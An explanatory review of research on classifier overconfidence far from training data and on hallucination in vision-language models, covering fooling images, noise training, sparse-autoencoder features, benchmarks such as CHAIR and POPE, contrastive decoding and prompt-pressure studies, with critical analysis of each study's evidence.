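Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how confident a classifier could be about an image that people cannot recognise. They tested AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on handwritten digits. They searched for images with a program that imitated evolution. It kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, picked one at random, changed it slightly and ran it through the classifier. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image.

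They stored the images in two ways. In one, each pixel could change independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes.

| Classifier | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
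| ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The 88 per cent score was similar to the classifier's score on real photographs. Static was much less effective against the ImageNet classifier, but it still received at least 99 per cent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Following the gradient of a class's probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence.

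The patterns often contained features typical of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated these features, and removing some of the copies often slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the classifier relies more on local details than on the structure of the whole object. Extra rows of buttons therefore increase its confidence that an image shows a remote control, even when there are more rows than on any real one.

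These labels depended on the input, because the program had to change the image repeatedly to obtain them. Some also depended on the particular network. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second ImageNet network of the same design from different starting weights. Both networks gave the same label to about 64 per cent of the images, but only 6 per cent of the images received the same label with at least 99 per cent confidence from both. When they averaged the scores of three differently designed networks, the search still found images with at least 90 per cent average confidence for 231 classes.

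Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the classification task itself. A classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, so it only has to place boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide up every possible image, including static. The region labelled "lion" may therefore be much larger than the part that contains photographs of lions, and an image far from the region's boundary can receive high confidence without resembling any of those photographs. A generative model could in principle also estimate how probable the image is, and lower its confidence in the label when that probability is low.

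Classifiers can also be confident about noise that nobody has optimised. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured this with smoothed random noise in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 83 per cent on noise and 95 per cent on real test photographs. An even split would have given each class 10 per cent. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 46 per cent on noise.

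### Why confidence grows with distance

Softmax has to divide 100 per cent of the probability among the known classes, but it could divide it evenly when the image is unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network instead gives nearly all of it to one class when the input is far enough from the training data.

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. As long as the same units have positive inputs, the network computes its logits with one linear formula. A network has a finite number of these formulas, each valid in its own region of possible inputs. An input that moves outwards from zero in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same rate, the gap between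 the leading class and the others grows without limit, and the leading class's probability approaches 100 per cent.

Take a network with a single input x, where the logit for "cat" is 2 × ReLU(x) and the logit for "dog" is always 1. For positive x, cat leads by 2x − 1, and

confidence in cat = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)))

Suppose the dogs in the training data had values near 0 and the cats had values near 1:

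| Input x | Cat's lead | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Dog | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | Cat | 73% |
| 3 | 5 | Cat | 99.3% |
| 10 | 19 | Cat | almost 100% |

An input of 10 is unlike any animal in the training data, yet the network assigns its label far higher confidence than it assigns a typical cat's. For negative x, the ReLU outputs zero and confidence in "dog" remains at 73 per cent however negative x becomes. This is the exception in the theorem, where the rates are equal. Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely in a normally trained network.

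Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the lead of 19 shrinks to 1.9 and confidence in cat falls to 87 per cent. But this only moves the problem to larger values of x. At x = 100, the lead of 199 shrinks to 19.9, so confidence is again almost 100 per cent.

The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a fixed range. To test whether the effect still occurs within that range, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by larger and larger factors until each network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network's confidence still exceeded 95 per cent for 99.9 per cent of the resulting images.

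Whether a classifier is highly confident far from its training data depends on its design. In a radial basis function network, the influence of each training example fades with distance, so an input far from all of them has logits near zero and the classes share the probability almost equally. The proof also does not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention heads do not reduce to a linear formula in each region.

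### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, could suppress the label when an image is unlike the training data. The simplest version rejects any image whose top probability falls below a threshold. This version works only if unfamiliar images receive lower confidence than familiar ones, but fooling images can receive equally high confidence.

Another detector, published in 2020, uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level. Its energy score is

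E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low energy suggests a familiar input. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but their energies differ, at −2.4 and 7.6. Energy doesn't help in the cat-and-dog example, where an input of 10 has an energy of −20 and a typical cat has −2.3, so the input of 10 appears more familiar than the cat.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed estimating the probability of the image itself, but this has also had problems. Hein and colleagues cite two studies in which generative models assigned high probability densities to images from datasets they were not trained on.

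A more direct remedy is to train the network on unfamiliar images. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the training data under a new label. For digits this failed. After each of 15 rounds, the search still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. For ImageNet, the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent after one round. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class. People had bred these pictures with the same kind of pattern-generating network used for the fooling images, so the classifier had apparently learned to detect how the images were made.

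Hein and colleagues instead trained on noise without adding a label. They minimised

usual loss on training images + λ × average log(top probability on noise)

The second term is smallest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. In a stronger version, the program first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as it can within set limits, then trains on the altered image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the reason for this step: ordinary noise training would need a great many samples to keep confidence low everywhere outside the training data. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

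| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Neither version made the classifier less accurate on its original task. Both lowered its confidence on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data, but not on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs like those it was trained on, but of other kinds of object. Training on noise reduced the classifier's confidence on images with an unusual structure, but not on ordinary photographs of things outside its ten classes.

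The theorem applies even to the stronger version. The CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9 per cent confidence when Hein and colleagues multiplied noise by a median factor of 45. A network trained on house numbers still classified half of the multiplied images with more than 95 per cent confidence after their pixels were returned to the valid range.

### Concepts found in noise

A classifier's label doesn't show what happened inside the network. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked inside transformers for meaningful activity caused by noise. They propose that a transformer imposes familiar concepts on unclear input and that this leads to hallucinated output.

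Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) sets out the reason for using one. Networks are thought to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so a single number inside the network may contribute to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity h as

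h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength (zero or positive), and b is a constant. Training reduces the sum of the approximation's squared error and a penalty on the total strength. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

Suresh and colleagues generated 1.3 million images of random noise and ran them through a CLIP vision transformer, which had been trained to match images with captions on 1.4 billion pairs. For each of the model's 12 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder only on the activity the noise produced, using 49,152 features to describe the 768 numbers in the residual stream.

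To find out what the features meant, they ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP and applied two tests to a random sample of features:

- **Purity.** They took the 16 photographs that activated a feature most and compared the meanings of their labels, using CLIP's own text vectors. A feature was pure if the average similarity exceeded 0.75, where 1 is the maximum.
- **Steering.** They added the feature's direction to CLIP's activity while it processed 32 photographs that did not activate the feature. A feature was steerable if all 32 changed to its label. They tried a range of strengths to find one that worked.

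Many features were pure, and some, mostly in early and middle layers, were also steerable. Features in early layers responded to textures and positions in the image. One feature in the sixth layer responded to furry dogs and another to cheeseburgers. The last layer had features for elephants, cats' faces and jack-o'-lanterns.

### What random directions might score

These results do not establish that CLIP detects elephants in noise. The autoencoder found a direction in which noise changes CLIP's activity, and the researchers labelled it "elephant" because of its response to photographs. An arbitrary direction might pass the same tests.

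In a simple example, a network's internal activity consists of two numbers, which are also its logits for "elephant" and "cat". Elephant photographs produce (5, 0) and cat photographs produce (0, 5). Nobody chose the direction (0.8, 0.6) for its meaning. Elephants score 4 along it and cats score 3, so the photographs that activate it most are all elephants, and it counts as pure. Adding ten times this direction to a neutral state of (0, 0) gives (8, 6), which the network labels "elephant", so the direction also counts as steerable.

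CLIP's activity has 768 dimensions and ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so an arbitrary direction would favour one label much less clearly and might usually fail to change CLIP's label. Only a measurement could settle this, and Suresh and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Their steering test shows that some of the directions can change CLIP's label, but the experimenters shifted the activity themselves, and the strength of that shift may not match anything that noise produces.

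To check whether the features recur, Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders from different random starting points. The sets shared 35 per cent of their combined features in the first three layers, 14 per cent in layers five and six, and 25 per cent in deeper layers. They interpret the dip as a stage where the network explores many possible meanings. It could equally mean that the autoencoders describe the middle layers less reliably.

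### More active features in scrambled inputs

In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary photographs and text, then counted the active features as they scrambled the input. They cut photographs into square patches and shuffled them. They also shuffled text for Pythia-160m, a small language model, either one word at a time or in longer runs. The largest increases were in the middle layers:

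| Input | Unscrambled | Large pieces shuffled | Small pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, layer 6 | 966 | 974 | 1,004 |
| Text, layer 9 | 68 | 71 | 149 |

The number of active features more than doubled for text but rose by only 4 per cent for photographs, where no other layer gained more than about eight features. The image autoencoders were also not very sparse, and in most layers they had more active features than the 768 numbers they encoded.

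Suresh and colleagues take the increase in active features as a sign that the models impose more structure as the input becomes less structured. But the increase may come partly from the measuring tool, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activity may need more features to approximate unfamiliar activity. The link with errors was also modest. The number of active features in the sixth layer predicted whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph with a score of 65, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

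### Predicting unfaithful summaries

In the third experiment, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-following language model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate program, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (fully faithful to the article) to 1 (most hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict each summary's score from the features its article had activated in Gemma.

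The best predictions came from layer 11 and explained about 27 per cent of the variation in scores for articles new to the predictor. They sorted summaries into the better and worse halves with 73 per cent accuracy. Features from layer 18 predicted nothing. The article's features therefore give some warning of a bad summary, but this may be because they reflect its length or subject, and some articles may be harder to summarise.

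The method detected wrong answers less well in other tests. On the same scale from 50 to 100, it scored about 64 at best on TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and about 71 on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, it scored at most 54, while a simpler method that compares the wording of several answers scored 66. The energy score stayed close to 50 in all of these tests.

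To test for a causal effect, Suresh and colleagues selected the ten features in layer 11 that contributed most to the predictions and set them to zero while Gemma processed each article. The average hallucination score of the 252 worst summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary had invented a completion date for a review of care homes in Wales, and the new version left it out. Another had offered a moral about staying positive in place of the facts about a boy with cancer, which the new version gave.

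This intervention changed Gemma's output, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the summaries started with the worst scores in the set, so almost any disturbance that changed what Gemma wrote would probably have improved their average. Suresh and colleagues report no comparison with ten randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the improvement depended on the ones they selected.

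The evidence linking noise to false sentences also comes from three different models. CLIP received noise but does not write text, Pythia received scrambled words, and Gemma wrote its unfaithful summaries from ordinary, coherent articles. No experiment showed that a feature activated by noise led the same model to make a false statement.

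## Answering questions about an image from the question alone, from 2015

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question and writes an answer, so researchers can check directly whether the picture affected the answer. VQA, a widely used test set released in 2015, contained questions that people had written while looking at photographs. Models soon answered many of them correctly, but part of this success did not depend on the photographs.

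A model could guess answers from the questions alone for two reasons. People mostly ask about things they can see, so "yes" is a good guess for "Is there a clock on the tower?" Some answers are also far more common than others, because most bananas are yellow and most snow is white. A vision-language model's language prior is the set of answers it would favour from the text alone.

### Balanced pairs and shifted answers

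Suppose a test pairs 100 photographs with the question "What colour is the banana?", and the banana is yellow in 80 of them and green in 20. A program that always answers "yellow" scores 80 per cent without using the photographs.

In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues released VQA v2, which pairs most photographs with a similar one that has a different answer to the same question. Each yellow banana now has a green partner, and each green one a yellow partner. A program that ignores the photographs must give the same answer to both members of a pair, so it can be right about one of them at most. A year later came VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", which rearranges the existing questions so that answers common in the training data are rare in the test. The table applies both methods to the banana example:

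| Test | Yellow | Green | Score for always answering "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Balanced pairs | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Shifted answers | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A low score on shifted answers does not always mean that a program ignored the photograph. If a blurred picture favours green by 2 to 1, but the training data had four yellow bananas for every green one, Bayes' rule still favours yellow by 2 to 1. Yellow is then the best answer for data like the training set, though it is usually wrong in the shifted test. A program could also score well on that test without using the photographs, by favouring answers that were rare in training.

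Balanced pairs avoid both problems, but some questions have no suitable pair. Most later test sets have no pairs at all, so current models can still answer many of their questions without the image.

### Invented objects in captions

A caption is harder to mark than a one-word answer because it can mention any number of things. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), introduced in 2018, compares the objects in a caption with a list of those that annotators marked in the photograph. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, describe its two scores, one for objects and one for sentences. When each caption counts as one unit, they are:

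CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

A photograph shows a taxi and a pedestrian. One caption mentions a taxi and a person, and another mentions a taxi, a person, a truck and a suitcase. Two of the six object mentions, the truck and the suitcase, are invented, so CHAIR-I is 33 per cent. One of the two captions mentions an invented object, so CHAIR-S is 50 per cent.

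Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, point out that CHAIR covers only 80 object categories and a fixed list of synonyms. If a model invents a chandelier and chandeliers are not on the list, the score does not change. The formulas also do not count a wrong colour, number or position.

Cautious captions also do better on both scores. A caption that mentions only the taxi gets a perfect score, although it leaves out the pedestrian. CHAIR-S depends heavily on length too, so a model can improve its score by writing less. If each object mentioned has a 5 per cent chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14 per cent chance of containing an invention, and one with twelve has a 46 per cent chance.

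### POPE's yes-or-no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from 2023, avoids the problem of length by asking about one object at a time, as in "Is there a bottle in the image?" Half of the questions ask about an object that is present, and the other half ask about an absent object chosen in one of three ways. The random setting picks any absent object, the popular setting picks those most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial setting picks those closely associated with what the photograph shows, such as a knife for a picture of a fork.

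Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, in all three settings. On one set of photographs, its accuracy was 83.7 per cent in the random setting, 78.2 in the popular one and 75.1 in the adversarial one. The model made more mistakes when the absent object was more plausible. Without any image, its accuracy in the random setting on another set of photographs was 47.6 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve and what balancing the questions was meant to produce.

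POPE reports four scores:

accuracy = correct answers / all answers

precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions where the object is present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows three imaginary programs, each answering 50 questions about objects that are present and 50 about objects that are absent:

| Program | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
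|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily says "yes" | 45 | 20 | 75% | 69% | 90% | 78% |
| Readily says "no" | 35 | 10 | 75% | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| Always says "yes" | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The first program invents twice as many objects as the second, yet it has the same accuracy and a higher F1. Accuracy counts a missed object and an invented one equally, so it is a poor measure of invention. In the random setting, LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 92.1 per cent and a recall of 72.8 per cent, which implies that out of every 100 questions it missed about 14 objects and invented about 3. Most of the errors that lower its POPE score are therefore missed objects, not hallucinations in the usual sense.

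POPE also names the object in each question. A model might correctly answer "no" when asked whether a photograph contains a truck and still add a truck to its own caption, where earlier words such as "taxi" and "street" make "truck" more probable.

### Subtracting the language prior

Ma and colleagues show with a small example that the words in a prompt can take the place of the image. When they began a prompt with "On the road" instead of "In this picture", the model's logit for "car" rose considerably. It also rose when the image was blank.

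Contrastive decoding tries to correct for this by running the model twice, once with the real image and once with an image that is distorted or missing. Whatever the model favours in the second run presumably comes from the text, so the program subtracts it:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the image − α × logit with the distorted image

The weight α sets the strength of the correction, and many studies use 1. Suppose the question is whether there is a fork on the table:

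| | Yes | No | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes, 62% |
| Distorted image | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes, 88% |
| Corrected | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | No, 73% |

The model leans towards "yes" with the real image, but less strongly than it does when it can barely use the image. The real image must therefore have provided evidence against a fork, and the correction changes the answer to "no".

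The distorted image gives "yes" a lead of 2 in log-odds, which here stands for the prior. The real image reduces this lead to 0.5, so its evidence is worth −1.5. The corrected lead is −1, which is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5. The subtraction keeps the prior but counts the image's evidence twice, or 1 + α times when the weight is α. In circular inference, the same kind of overcounting makes a person too sure of what they see. Here it might compensate for a model that gives the image too little weight, but nothing guarantees that twice is the right amount.

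The methods differ mainly in the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. Ma and colleagues use a blank image. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a photograph of something else, on the grounds that the language prior stays much the same from one image to the next. A photograph chosen at random worked about as well as one selected carefully, and the method added about 10 per cent to the running time.

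The subtraction can also rank an absurd word above a sensible one. If a sensible word has a logit of 3 in both runs, its corrected logit is 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. An absurd word with a logit of −4 in the first run and −12 in the second gets 2 × (−4) − (−12) = 4, which is higher. Most methods therefore include a plausibility filter, which discards any word whose probability with the real image is below a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most probable word's.

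### When the prior was right

Contrastive decoding cannot distinguish a bias from a sound inference, because both appear in the second run. If the table in the fork example did have a fork on it, half hidden by a napkin, the arithmetic would be the same. The photograph would show too little of the fork to be good evidence, the model would rightly infer it from the question and the setting, and the correction would change a true "yes" to a false "no".

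A model also needs its language prior for words such as "the" and "of", which hold a sentence together but which an image gives no evidence for. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (2024) examines M3ID, a method that suppresses the language prior more strongly as the text gets longer. Moving far from the prior disrupted these words, and the quality of the writing fell.

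### NoLan

In NoLan ("No-Language-Hallucination Decoding"), the second run has no image at all. Ren and colleagues based it on two experiments meant to show whether LLaVA-1.5's errors came from the image encoder or the language model.

Ren and colleagues collected POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its image encoder alone. They compared the encoder's vector for each photograph with the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". This comparison correctly identified whether the object was present in 83 per cent of cases. They concluded that the encoder had detected the objects reliably and that the language prior was the main cause of the errors.

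Their other figures undermine this. The encoder's precision was 83.7 per cent and its recall 98.3 per cent. Combined with an accuracy of 83 per cent, these figures imply that the object was present in about 82 per cent of the photographs, so answering "present" every time would have scored almost as well. In the remaining photographs, where LLaVA-1.5 had invented the object, the encoder recognised its absence only about 15 per cent of the time. The experiment suggests that LLaVA-1.5 often fails to report an object that its encoder has detected, but it is weak evidence about why the model invents objects.

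In the second experiment, they compared the model's answer probabilities with and without the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones, so the image changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong. A dominant prior would have this effect, but so would a photograph in which the object was hard to make out. A prior does seem to explain one of their examples, in which a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 counted seven dwarfs in a picture of Snow White with six. It also answered seven without the picture.

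The simpler version of NoLan uses a weight of 1. The other version, NoLan-Plus, sets the weight separately for each token:

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, so the weight α grows as the two runs become more alike. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, α stays between 0.8 and 1.6. It varies little within that range, and the average divergences for wrong and right answers give weights of about 1.59 and 1.45. If the two runs were identical, their logits would not differ and no weight could change the answer, so NoLan can only amplify information that the model has already taken from the image.

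On one set of photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy averaged 81.4 per cent over POPE's three settings with ordinary decoding, 85.2 with the simpler NoLan and 85.6 with NoLan-Plus. The largest gain for any model and setting was 8.4 points. The precision and recall that Ren and colleagues report for the simpler version in the random setting make it possible to count the two kinds of error separately, per 100 questions:

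| Model | Invented, before | Invented, after | Missed, before | Missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| InstructBLIP | 9 | 1 | 10 | 13 |

InstructBLIP, another open model of about the same size, invented far fewer objects with NoLan but missed more of the objects that were there. Its score on counting questions in another test also fell, from 75 to 62. These losses are to be expected if the method also suppresses some correct inferences.

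### Whether the subtraction causes the improvement

Bendre and colleagues looked for the cause of such gains in VCD, SID and instruction contrastive decoding, but did not test NoLan. If these methods work as intended, they should lower the score for "yes" when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present.

They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 POPE questions and examined its "yes" answers, of which about 3,450 were right and 260 wrong. VCD raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.60 for the right answers and 3.32 for the wrong ones, and it pushed 96.5 per cent of the wrong answers further towards "yes". In the fork example, the distorted image made "yes" more likely, but for most of these questions the noise made "yes" less likely, presumably because the model could no longer make out the object. The subtraction therefore raised the odds of "yes" instead of lowering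 them. SID also pushed both groups towards "yes". The misleading instruction pushed the wrong answers towards "no", but by only 0.17, while "yes" typically led by about 3.

The model contained the information needed for a selective correction. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity, and from layer 8 onwards the classifier could detect whether the object was present. But the second run contained nearly the same information, so most of it cancelled out in the subtraction.

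They then replaced the correction with one fixed number, added to the score for "yes" on every question. The best number gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, higher than any of the three contrastive methods. They chose it using the same questions, which inflates the result, but a fixed number contains no information about any photograph and only changes how readily the model says "yes". LLaVA-1.5 missed about four times as many objects as it invented in this test, so saying "yes" more readily could raise its accuracy without improving how it used the image.

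For captions, the explanation seems to be the way the program picks words. Ordinary sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The plausibility filter removes improbable words and so makes sampling more like greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object (CHAIR-S) for three open models:

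| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with filter | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with filter | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, did best with every model. For two of the three models, the filter worked better without the subtraction. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA-1.5's score improved, falling from 57.2 to 51.4.

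The same doubt applies to NoLan, because Ren and colleagues used sampling as their baseline. LLaVA-1.5 reached 85.5 per cent with greedy decoding in Bendre and colleagues' test, almost exactly NoLan-Plus's average on photographs from the same source. The two studies may have worded their prompts differently, so only a direct comparison could show how much of the gain comes from the subtraction. A plausible reason for the similar scores is that counting the evidence more than once tends to widen the gap between the leading answer and the rest, so sampling rarely picks another.

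NoLan-Plus also made LLaVA-1.5 more confident on POPE. The entropy of the model's answers, which measures how widely probability is spread across them, fell from 0.65 to 0.38. Ren and colleagues treat lower entropy as a sign of better calibration, but entropy alone cannot show whether confidence matches accuracy.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey that appeared a month after Bendre and colleagues' paper, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against invented objects. Bendre and colleagues analyzed the layers of only one model, and newer variants may behave differently. But comparing a new method only with sampling does not address their objection.

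### Prompts that overstate a count

The text can mislead a model about a particular picture as well as about pictures in general. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with about 7 billion parameters to count the objects in photographs. When a model counted correctly, they asked it to describe the same photograph, using a prompt that overstated the number of objects by one to five. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image".

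With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the prompt's false number in about 20 to 40 per cent of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80 or 90 per cent of cases, however exaggerated it was. Given a picture of nine cats and a prompt that mentioned 59, a model would describe 59.

Rudman and colleagues count the responses as hallucinations because the prompts refer explicitly to the image and the models describe the extra objects in detail, though a person might read such a prompt as an invitation to play along. The models had counted correctly when asked directly, so an inability to see the objects is not a sufficient explanation. They were less sure of larger counts, however, and gave the true number a lower probability once there were more than four objects. For two of the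 models, acceptance of the false number was moderately correlated with this uncertainty (0.37 and 0.46), but for the third the correlation was only 0.1. This is roughly what precision weighting would predict, with the text gaining influence as the visual evidence weakens.

To find where the false number entered the answer, Rudman and colleagues disabled the models' attention heads one at a time. They replaced each head's output with its average, so that it no longer passed on anything specific to the prompt, and checked how often the model switched to the true count. They then disabled the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the others. As a control, they disabled the same number of heads chosen at random from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of responses with each count:

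| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False count, all heads working | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False count, random heads disabled | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| False count, selected heads disabled | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True count, all heads working | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True count, selected heads disabled | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

The control makes this strong evidence that the selected heads carry the false number from the prompt into the answer. The true count was still available in the network, since it appeared once those heads were disabled. Removing these heads prevented false outputs, whereas removing connections caused them in Hoffman and McGlashan's simulation of hallucinated voices.

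The heads that Rudman and colleagues had selected for counting also affected answers about colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, for example by calling a banana purple, LLaVA-OneVision followed the prompt 99 per cent of the time. Disabling the heads reduced this to 5 per cent, although the model avoided naming a colour in 16 per cent of responses. The rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 per cent in Janus-Pro. Scores on general tests, including POPE, changed by no more than two points. In a sentence-copying task, Qwen2-VL's score dropped from 100 to 96 per cent.

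Many of the heads were in the first layer, before the network has done much to combine the text with the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different image encoders but are built on the same language model, and five of the ten most effective heads were the same in both, so the copying seems to come mainly from the language model. Copying is useful in ordinary text, where a number in the question is usually correct. Larger models may copy with other heads, or less often.

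### Ghost-100

In Rudman and colleagues' photographs, the model could find the right answer by counting. Ghost-100 is a set of artificial images in which the answer is deliberately missing, such as a name badge with blurred lettering or a clock with no readable time. The badge image still shows that the name cannot be read, so the correct response is to say that.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, put the same request to three open models with five degrees of pressure:

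1. A question about whether the name is clearly visible, to be answered yes or no.
2. A polite request to attempt a transcription.
3. An instruction to transcribe the name accurately.
4. A statement that the model is required to provide the name.
5. A demand for the name at once, without refusal or explanation.

Human annotators judged whether each of the 3,000 responses per model contained an invented answer. Every model invented answers much more often at the second level than at the first. The increase may have little to do with pressure, because the first-level prompt asks whether the name is legible, while the second-level prompt assumes that there is something to transcribe. At higher levels, each model at some point invented fewer answers when the prompt became stronger.

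The example responses show that some of the content comes from learned expectations. One model correctly stated that the time on a clock was not visible. At the third level it gave the time as 10:10, and at the fourth it added that clock advertisements often use this time because it looks symmetrical. At the fifth it gave the time as 9:07. The 10:10 answer is plainly a learned expectation, but the model presented its explanation of why that time is common as a comment on what the clock showed.

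Hong and colleagues suggest that the most forceful prompts resemble abuse and trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training. In one example that supports this, a model asked about a badge invented two names at lower levels of pressure, then declined at the fifth level, saying that revealing the name might compromise somebody's privacy. The statistics count this refusal as a success, although it implies that there was a legible name to reveal. The pressure suppressed the false answer but did not make the model better at recognising that the information was missing.

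Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, extended the set to 800 images and nine open models. They added scenes that imply an object without containing it, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. Fixed rules now decided whether an answer was invented. The percentage of invented answers followed several patterns:

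| Model | Level 1 | Level 5 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6 | 63.8 | Highest at every level |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1 | 41.8 | Higher under strong pressure |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4 | 37.6 | Higher under strong pressure |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5 | 0.1 | Peak of 13.5 at level 3 |

A fifth model, InternVL2.5-8B, stayed between 14.1 and 14.6 per cent throughout. Pressure evidently does not affect all models in the same way, and a model's training seems to matter more than how firmly the user insists.

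Problems with some of the images and prompts make these figures harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to check the images, and 717 of the 800 strictly met the design. In one category of scenes that imply an absent object, only 78 per cent passed, so a few of the "invented" objects may have been visible. The stronger prompts for these scenes also change the task, so a model that answers "present" may be following its instructions. At the fourth level, the prompts tell the model to answer "present" when uncertain, and at the fifth, to do so unless it is completely certain that the object is absent.

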